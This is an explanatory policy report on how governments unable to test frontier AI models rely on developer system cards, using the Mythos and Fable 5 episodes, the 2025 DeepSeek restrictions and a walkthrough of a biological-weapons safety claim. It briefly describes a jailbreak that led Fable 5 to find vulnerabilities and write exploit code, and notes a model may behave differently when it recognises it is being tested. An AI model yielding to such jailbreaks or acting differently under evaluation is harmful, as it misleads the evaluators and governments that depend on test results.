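# How governments that cannot test frontier AI models rely on developer system cards

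## What evidence exists for a government that cannot test a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, build these models and sell access to them around the world. Before releasing a model, the company tests it for dangerous abilities and checks how well its safeguards work. It publishes many of the results in a system card (some developers call it a model card), which describes the model's abilities, safety tests, safeguards and remaining risks. A few outside bodies also test some models before release. Most governments get access to a new model only when their citizens, banks and ministries do, and nearly everything they know about its risks comes from documents that others wrote.

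A non-testing state is a government that has no access to frontier models before release, or lacks the staff and tools to test them. Take Norway as an example, and suppose that an American company releases a model on a Monday that no Norwegian agency has seen. By Friday a hospital wants to use it to draft discharge letters, a bank wants it to answer customers and review code, and two ministries have to decide whether to allow this. Norway does have people who can read the developer's documentation closely. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a research laboratory in Oslo, has done so for two Anthropic models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares their card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. CAISS assessed only the documentation and did not evaluate the models.

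A tester's access determines what it can learn about a model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Most frontier developers keep the weights to themselves and sell black-box access, which lets a customer send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model's internals. A Norwegian ministry can buy this access on the day a model is released, but it will be testing the model together with its safeguards. These are the measures that stop the model from giving dangerous help, including refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on accounts. If the model declines to explain how to break into a hospital network, the ministry cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer, whereas the developer can find out by switching the filter off.

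Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before it is released to customers or the public. It matters more than later testing because the developer can still change the safeguards or delay the release in response to the results.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are a partial exception. A state with enough hardware and skilled staff can test one as thoroughly as it likes, but only once everyone else has it too. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A country that tests only open models therefore sees dangerous cyber abilities only after closed models already have them.

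### Who can test before release

The first source of evidence is the developer, which has the weights, can disable the safeguards, and sets the timetable. It may also bring in outside evaluators under contract, such as the London firm Apollo Research.

The UK has built the strongest government testing body, UK AISI, a directorate of the British science and technology ministry. In April 2026 The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that it had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill. It turned out to depend on Washington's goodwill too. In September 2026 the White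 House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The US government dropped the request after 17 days. Even the best-equipped foreign tester can therefore be left unable to test new models for two weeks at another government's request, which can be long enough to cover a whole release.

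The United States has two channels, one civilian and one classified. The civilian channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that the institute signed the first agreements for access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before and after release. The center was recently renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its task as making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of abilities that threaten national security. The classified channel comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs security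 agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The order also sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. It rules out using that scheme to create a licensing requirement.

Beyond these two countries, the number of institutes is a poor guide to the amount of access. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of official AI testing bodies: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The think tank CEPA adds institutes in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China, for a total of fourteen, all but the EU's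 national. Other counts differ by a few because there is no agreed definition of an institute.

Far fewer of them get early access to models. Anthropic describes arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes that include early access and the sharing of technical information, and it has signed a similar memorandum with Australia. That memorandum provides for joint evaluations, but in May 2026 the Australian institute was still "being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Membership of the network gives a country colleagues and shared methods, but it does not oblige any developer to provide access to a model.

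The EU has legal power that Britain lacks, but it has had less access to frontier models. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Yet The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency obtained Anthropic's Mythos 5 for testing only in September, after negotiations. Norway, in the example, has neither the legal power nor the early access.

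### What a government may have to decide

In practice, a government faces four specific decisions that call for different evidence. The question "Is this model safe?" is too broad for any ministry to act on.

A government that cannot test a frontier model can allow, restrict or ban a service in its territory. To decide, it needs to know whether the model adds a serious danger to the public beyond that of existing products, and whether a restriction would have any effect. The developer of a closed model can block a country's users, but copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation regardless of the law, and a ban mostly restricts the hospitals and banks that obey it. If the government makes no decision, the service is still on sale and doctors can open their own accounts.

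A government can buy the model for its own use, in which case it has to judge whether the model does the job better, and at less risk, than a rival model or the present way of working. A buyer can ask for documents and trial runs before it signs, which gives it leverage that a regulator of foreign companies often lacks. It also has to consider whether the service will remain available, which a safety test of the model cannot predict. Simula recounts that in 2026 an emergency US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting down both models for every user worldwide.

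A government that cannot test a frontier model can still warn critical sectors about it. Warnings are needed even if nobody in the country has bought the model or the government has banned it, because attackers might still use it. Hospitals and banks want to know which of their systems have become easier to break into, and how soon they must patch them. The American order combines warnings with help by instructing agencies to ease access to cyber defence tools, which may include the frontier models themselves, for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A government that cannot test these models can pass on a warning, but it has no such models to offer.

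Finally, it can set conditions of use. The health ministry might allow the model to draft letters but require a doctor to sign each one, ban patient names from prompts, or require logs. This is probably the most common of the four decisions, and it needs the most detailed evidence: how often the model errs at a given task, what kinds of errors it makes, and whether a tired reader would notice them.

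A ministry that decides on little evidence may keep a useful tool out of its hospitals, or it may approve a faulty one and discover the faults only after patients encounter them.

### The documents

A non-testing state has five main kinds of document to work from.

The developer writes the system card, which covers one model or a few closely related ones, and normally publishes it around the time of release. Customers, journalists, researchers and regulators all read the same text, which developers do not tailor to a particular setting such as a Norwegian hospital.

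UK AISI publishes evaluations of individual models, studies of single questions across many models, and a broader Frontier AI Trends Report. The evaluations of individual models have no fixed schedule. The institute works for the British government first, and other governments read what it chooses to publish.

CAISI also publishes assessments, but foreign governments cannot count on a steady supply. The latest on its site covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The executive order provides for sharing the classified cyber assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but has no provision for sharing them with other governments.

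The International AI Safety Report surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage those risks. Thirty countries commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. Its first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. It gives policymakers an overview of the whole field, so it is not a useful source on a model released last week.

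Legal disclosures are the newest kind of evidence. California's law SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and foreign governments can read it like anyone else. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which is a safety report on each model with systemic risk. A government outside the EU has no right to a copy.

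### Complete, timely, checkable

How much any of these documents is worth to a ministry depends on three tests.

A document is complete if the decision-maker can find the answer to their question in it. A developer can fill two hundred pages with results on biological weapons and hacking, and the health ministry may still not learn whether the model drops a drug allergy when it summarises a Norwegian patient record. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises evaluators short of time and money to settle first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. This advice suits readers just as well. A ministry that writes down its answers before opening the system card will notice the gaps much faster. Singapore's institute has also pointed out that testing a model is different from testing the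 whole system that people use. The hospital will buy a product that combines the model with record software and instructions, and staff will use it according to their own habits. The developer of the model has probably tested none of that.

A document is timely if it arrives before the decision it informs, so the same report can be early for one ministry and too late for another. A warning to banks is most useful before attackers have the model. A procurement office can wait until it signs the contract, and a ministry can change conditions of use later if it wrote a review date into them. The 30-day window in the American order gives American agencies and the partners they help to choose time before such decisions.

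A document is checkable if an outsider could find an error in it, whether or not anyone has looked. The developer or institute must have disclosed enough about the test, and outsiders must have the means to repeat it. Many of the most impressive results do not meet this standard. CAISS found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card, because the results depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the company does not offer to customers. CAISS found similar practices across the industry.

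There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should withhold sensitive details such as test questions on chemical, biological or cyber attack, which could help an attacker or leak into the training of the next model. This makes the results about the gravest dangers the hardest for outsiders to verify. The classified American process is even more secretive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside able to catch a mistake.

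A ministry can apply this last test without any engineers. For each number its decision relies on, it can ask what someone would need to prove the number wrong, and whether anyone outside the company has it.

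## What have governments without access relied on so far?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In the system card, which Euronews (2026) quoted the next day, the company said it had held the model back from sale because of a "large increase in capabilities". It instead gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, who were to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had a comparable tool. The Decoder counted twelve American companies in the core group, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. Anthropic also committed $100 million in credits to its partners, according to The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026).

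Most governments therefore had nothing to allow, ban or buy, but they still had to decide how to warn their hospitals, banks and power companies about a model they could not use. They could read Anthropic's announcement and system card and ask the company questions. From 13 April they could also read UK AISI's test report.

### European agencies ask for access

In the days after the announcement, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cyber security agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given the agency meaningful insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. Private talks may well yield more than a system card does, because the agency can ask about its own concerns. But nobody outside the talks can check the answers, and the BSI could not check them either.

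The EU's own bodies had less to report. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, declined to tell POLITICO whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office had a standing dialogue with the company under the Code of Practice, but a question about whether it covered Mythos went unanswered. The EU's AI Act was little help at this stage. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft it, pointed out that its duties apply once a developer places a model on the European market, and Anthropic had not released Mythos. The duties also apply to a model that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. A Commission spokesman said only that it was examining what EU law implied.

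A month later, the AI Office had nonetheless formed a view of the model. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament on 6 May, "In our analysis of the model, we have seen it presents significant capabilities." At the same hearing she confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not produced access, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Since the office could not run the model, it must have worked from what others had written or told it. The system card and UK AISI's report are the obvious candidates, but that is an inference, because Sioli named neither in the remarks that LaCasse quotes.

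The Commission meanwhile pressed for more, and its spokesman said it would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice. In May, George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's side of the discussions, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new OpenAI model with similar cyber abilities, so that European institutions and utilities could prepare their defences.

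Some European officials thought the argument over access was getting too much attention. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said at the same hearing that the issue was wider than Mythos and that governments should not neglect the basic protections already in EU cyber security law. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, expected a few painful years but no "doomsday", since companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and fix their own flaws. Neither claim depends on knowing exactly how capable Mythos is, so both were easier to defend than a precise estimate would have been.

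Around the start of June, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on what Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes as arrangements for "secure access". heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that they also had to settle how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used its model, an issue that had received little notice. An agency that uses Mythos to examine its own software may reveal that software's weaknesses to Anthropic. The two sides were still negotiating when the US government intervened.

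### Banks and their supervisors

Financial regulators reacted faster than almost anyone else. Banks often run decades-old software alongside modern cloud services, and many depend on the same few cloud providers, so one flaw can affect a large part of the financial system. In Washington, the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, admitted that no governance framework existed for such models.

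*German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (Sims) reports that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, joined talks with the country's banks, its finance ministry and BaFin, the financial watchdog. BaFin told firms to prepare for newly discovered vulnerabilities that they would have to fix quickly. On 21 April the Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, asked for access to Mythos itself. "All relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions," he said in a speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His concern was partly commercial, because a few big American companies could examine their systems with a tool that their European rivals lacked.

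Retail Banker International, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic was then preparing to give some European and British banks access within days or weeks, subject to security checks. Under that plan, a bank in Frankfurt could have been running the model while its supervisor and the BSI could still only read about it. The bank would then be a useful source for its supervisor, though it would have its own reasons to play down what it found in its systems.

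India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, consulted foreign regulators, domestic lenders and government officials. It initially judged that Mythos could raise cyber risk by speeding up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Other regulators broadly agreed, but this is weak confirmation because the bank had no access to the model and had based its view partly on talks with them. It was considering direct talks with Anthropic. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's payment systems, wanted early access together with a few banks. That looked difficult to arrange, because Anthropic kept the model on tightly controlled servers in the United States and testing it would have required holding Indian data abroad. On 26 April India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, issued a "high-severity" advisory on frontier models, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In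 flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*.

Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, said on 20 April that it was monitoring Anthropic's Mythos along with its peers and expected financial firms to "be on the front foot". In a letter dated 8 May, described by the law firm Mallesons, it urged all licence holders to strengthen their cyber resilience urgently, citing frontier models in particular. The bank supervisor APRA also wrote to the industry it supervises, naming Mythos as an example of the models behind the threat. South Korean regulators called in the security chiefs of banks and insurers, and Singapore's central bank told firms to "redouble efforts" on their defences, according to techpartner.news' *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks*.

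The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the largest economies, met in London and concluded that powerful frontier models "may sharply increase cyber risks", according to a 1 June newsletter item from GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial markets. The board also warned that patching "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed". It planned a consultation on how financial institutions should adopt AI, with a final report due to the G20 in October.

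The warning about patching is the most useful part of these statements, because nearly every other authority was telling firms to patch faster. A bank that installs an untested fix can disable its own payment system. To weigh that risk against the risk of waiting, the bank would need to know how soon an attacker could exploit a particular flaw in its own software, which it could not learn from a general report on Mythos.

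None of the financial regulators' reported statements cites a test result or technical document as its basis. Some of their staff surely read the system card, but the regulators could have made the same statements based only on press reports, calls from worried banks and conversations with other regulators.

### What the official warnings cite

Cyber security agencies published longer texts, some of which identify their evidence. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre gave the plainest account. It wrote that it "has reviewed the published technical material" and that the model was "currently unavailable for independent testing". This shows that a state that could not test the model relied on the developer's publications, though not necessarily on the system card, since the phrase could also cover Anthropic's announcement. The card has also changed since it first came out. Anthropic lists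 corrections at the front, including to the findings of an outside evaluator, Eleos AI Research, so an agency that cites the card should record which version it read.

The Irish agency concluded that defenders had the advantage for now, because the large technology vendors had the model and there was no sign that attackers had anything comparable. This was reasonable in early spring, but events soon weakened it. Before the end of April, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts. Researchers also showed that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding vulnerabilities. An agency cannot learn from one model's system card who else has the same capabilities.

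The Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre (CSC) published a similar warning on 16 April. Its *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026) refers to an "article" by Anthropic and says that no independent evaluation had yet taken place because of the company's "responsible restricted approach". UK AISI had published one three days earlier. The mistake was small and probably did not change the advice to businesses. But the island is a British Crown dependency, about as close to the institute as a foreign government can be, and its advisory still did not reflect the test report.

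The Irish and Manx texts also share some wording. Both describe a change in "the way hardware and software vulnerabilities are identified and patched", and tell organisations to expect more disclosures over the coming months and to prioritise "patching discipline". One agency probably borrowed from the other, or both worked from a common draft. The text of the Irish statement is undated, so it is unclear which agency would have borrowed from the other. The two warnings are therefore best counted as roughly one independent judgement of the model.

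New Zealand's NCSC, which shares its name with Ireland's agency, relied on the same kind of evidence. Its advisory, *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, cites "a recent report from Anthropic" and notes that "Anthropic says" the model can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. This attribution is good practice because it shows readers that the agency is passing on a claim it has not confirmed. Singapore's cyber agency, CSA, was vaguer. Its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that frontier models can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find flaws and build attacks from months to hours, but names neither a model nor a source. The advisory came out eight days after Anthropic's announcement, so Mythos presumably prompted it, but nothing more can be inferred.

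Australia's case is different because its cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published advice twice. The first came on 9 April, two days after the announcement. By 30 April, ASD (2026) reported that "a clearer picture has emerged" and credited much of it to UK AISI, which had found that Mythos could complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in tests without active defenders. ASD also cited Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which had used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single release. This is the best documented use of foreign test results by a government without its own access. The British government also relied on UK AISI and cited its evaluation in an open letter to companies, The Record reported.

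The new evidence changed ASD's assessment of the threat more than its advice. The agency concluded from the British caveats about the result that existing defences still slow attackers who use AI. It concluded from the work on open-weight models that Australians could no longer safely assume that hostile actors would lag many months behind. But it said developments since 9 April "confirm the advice provided in our initial guidance", and again told organisations to patch promptly, expose fewer systems to the internet and rehearse their response to an attack. Its main new advice was to use AI for defence as well.

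The Australian agency documents its reliance on UK AISI, while the agencies in Ireland, the Isle of Man and New Zealand document their reliance on something Anthropic published. Singapore's reliance is only inferred. None of the five agencies names the system card. The closest thing to a documented reading of a card came later, from Simula's analysts in Norway.

Thin evidence did little harm here because the advice was sensible and took little effort to follow. A hospital that removes unused accounts and installs its updates is better off even if Anthropic exaggerated. The same evidence would not support a decision in which either choice could do serious harm, such as whether to disconnect a payment system until its operators had repaired it.

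### Access becomes a matter of US policy

On 9 June Anthropic released two new models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received the export-control directive barring foreigners from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

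The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said in a post reported by Fortune (2026) that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly.

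Anthropic disputed the importance of the finding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration. If that is right, the ban kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cyber security leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, made a similar argument in an open letter.

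Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations worked with Anthropic's teams for thousands of hours in total to attack Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. A foreign ministry that had read about those tests on 9 June would have had good reason to trust the safeguards, but it would still have lost the service on 12 June. The decision depended on a finding that a private company took to the US government, and on how American officials judged it.

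Britain had taken part in the testing but lost access like everyone else. Hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found that tools built on Fable 5 had stopped working without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The prime minister's office spent the weekend asking Washington for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. This was not a formal reply, and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* described the White House only as "poised to reject" the request. Britain got no exemption before the general ban ended. At the G7 summit that week, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" that countries run when critical services depend on one provider.

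Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June, in a letter seen by Reuters, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of these partners were American. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

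Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and passed blocked requests to an older model. A Norwegian bank that had measured how well Fable 5 reviewed its code in early June would have had to repeat the measurement in July.

Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which international members of Glasswing could have it. The EU had lost its early June offer within days and got access only in September, the month of the US government's hold on British testing. In the June settlement, Anthropic promised designated American agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing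 power to help test them. It did not promise the same to other governments.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued that shutting out allied governments and their safety institutes weakens the shared evidence they would need in a crisis. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the question of access has moved from open politics to national security. The American position also has reasons behind it. If a model can break into well-defended systems, each additional government with access is another place from which it could leak, and a state may reasonably want to repair its own networks first. But these reasons support widening access slowly and predictably more than they support an order that cut off British hospitals' access overnight.

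### The restrictions on DeepSeek in 2025

Governments had been much more willing to restrict an AI service fifteen months earlier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models, and its free app became one of the most downloaded in the world. Within a month Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had restricted it.

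Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January it asked the companies behind the app what personal data they collected, for what purpose, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate, and on 30 January it ordered them under European data protection law to stop processing Italian users' data.

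The next day, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek. It said the service endangered national information security because it was Chinese and sent data across the border, where it might leak. Australia followed on 4 February, when the head of the Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices. She cited an unacceptable security risk and referred to a threat analysis but did not describe it. Private citizens in both places could still use the app.

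South Korea investigated DeepSeek the most. Several ministries blocked the service on their own computers in early February. On 15 February the privacy regulator had new downloads suspended, after DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The regulator then examined where the app sent its data, and found that DeepSeek had passed prompts to a company in Beijing without users' consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

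None of the four governments cited a test of dangerous capabilities as grounds for its decision. CAISI published its own tests of DeepSeek's models only that September, long after these decisions. The Korean regulator came closest to testing anything, but it tested only how the app handled data. That was enough for the grounds the four governments chose. A regulator can find out where a service stores its data by reading the company's privacy policy, questioning the company and watching the app's network traffic, all without the model's weights or anyone's permission. The BSI could not have used a similar method in April 2026 to find out whether Mythos could break into a German bank.

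The same grounds limited what the restrictions could achieve. They applied to DeepSeek's own service, but R1's weights remained free to download. An Italian hospital could run the model on its own server and send nothing to China, which would meet the Garante's objection in full. But the Garante's order contained no information about how readily the model helps someone plan a cyberattack. An attacker running the same weights could also train away DeepSeek's built-in refusals.

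## How does a system card build a safety claim?

Italy's regulator could act against DeepSeek without reading a system card, because its objection was about personal data. A government worried about weapons or cyberattacks has little besides system cards to rely on, so it needs to know how a developer concludes from a set of tests that it can release a model.

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the model card in 2019 as a summary of a model's specifications, intended use and test results. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, puts OpenAI's cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 at one page each and its 2023 card for GPT-4 at 60 pages. The name changed to "system card" as developers began to document the wider system as well as the model, including the filters and monitoring around it.

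Anthropic's cards are far longer than OpenAI's recent ones. Khuu and colleagues report that the card for Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 200 pages, and the online review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports the same of one from September 2026. OpenAI's cards have become shorter again, with 60 pages for GPT-5, five for GPT-5.1, 27 for GPT-5.2 and 31 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Length is a poor measure of quality, but it affects how much of the argument a reader finds in one place. Five pages leave little room for the reasoning behind the tests, so an official in Oslo would have to look for it in earlier cards and in the Preparedness Framework, the policy in which OpenAI defines the dangerous abilities it tracks.

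A system card starts with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm with the model's help. Testers then run a test meant to approximate that threat, try to bring out the model's full ability, and record a score. The company compares the score with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. It then describes the safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and decides whether to release the model.

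Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, contains a good example: the claim that the model cannot replace a leading scientist in developing a new biological weapon. Fable and Mythos are again one model with two levels of safeguards. Version 5.2 followed in November, and its card has much the same layout.

### From the threat to the test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type of weapon.

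Anyone can dispute these definitions, but the choice of threats is harder to check. The policy has no threshold for offensive cyber operations, as the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, even though cyber incidents drove many of the changes in Anthropic's latest risk report. The company covers cyber risks in a separate framework, which it wrote to comply with laws such as California's and the EU's.

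Nobody can test CB-2 directly without helping someone develop a new weapon, so Anthropic used several substitutes. Specialists in biological and chemical defence planned imaginary attacks with the model and rated its help. In a second exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an invented crop disease. Two automated tests, built with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, measured how well the model could predict the behaviour of unfamiliar biological sequences. One also required the model to design new sequences.

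A biologist could judge from the card roughly how far each substitute is from the real danger. The crop exercise was defensive, and the teams produced plans but did not carry them out in a laboratory. Anthropic calls good results on the Dyno tests "necessary but insufficient" as early signs of the ability to design new sequences. Outsiders cannot repeat these tests because the exact sequences and goals are unpublished. Anthropic also plans to drop an older test on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It is losing confidence in that test because a good score may not mean that the design would work.

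### Elicitation and scores

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and computing power to bring out a model's full ability in testing. Too little of it can make a dangerous model look safe. Refusals would have spoiled many of the weapons tests, so Anthropic mostly gave its human testers an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training. Even that version sometimes refused or did poorly. Anthropic also suspects that it was somewhat weaker at science than the model it released, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the result.

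In Dyno's RNA test, Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use. In a separate trial, Anthropic allowed 24 hours and supplied eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Readers can see these limits but have to trust that the conclusion would hold with a much larger budget, such as the months a state weapons programme could spend. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the card, suggests that one automated test may have suffered from poor elicitation, but says it is difficult to be certain without more information. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

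Most of the automated scores were above the levels that Anthropic treats as notable. The first three tests below concern known weapons (CB-1) and the last two concern new ones (CB-2).

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA order checks | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
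| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above it |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | Score of a specialised protein model | Above it |

The human ratings were lower and less consistent. Experts scored the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0.

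Ratings from three chemists who disagree this much are weak evidence for any conclusion about chemical weapons. The *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts in total. Anthropic helpfully plots the individual ratings, but readers cannot see the conversations behind them.

The crop exercise fits Anthropic's conclusion least well. Teams with a plant disease specialist scored only slightly higher than teams with a general microbiologist, and the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise in this scenario. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so this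 result is some evidence that the model meets the threshold. But the evidence is limited to five teams in one exercise, and doing the task on paper is far from making a weapon.

### From a score to a threshold

Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The notable levels in the table are warning signs, and a model can pass them without crossing the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on four weaknesses that testers had described. The model rarely produces original ideas. It accepts the user's framing of a problem and offers plans that are too optimistic. It sometimes misreports the findings of published research. It gives confident estimates and laboratory plans that ignore practical limits.

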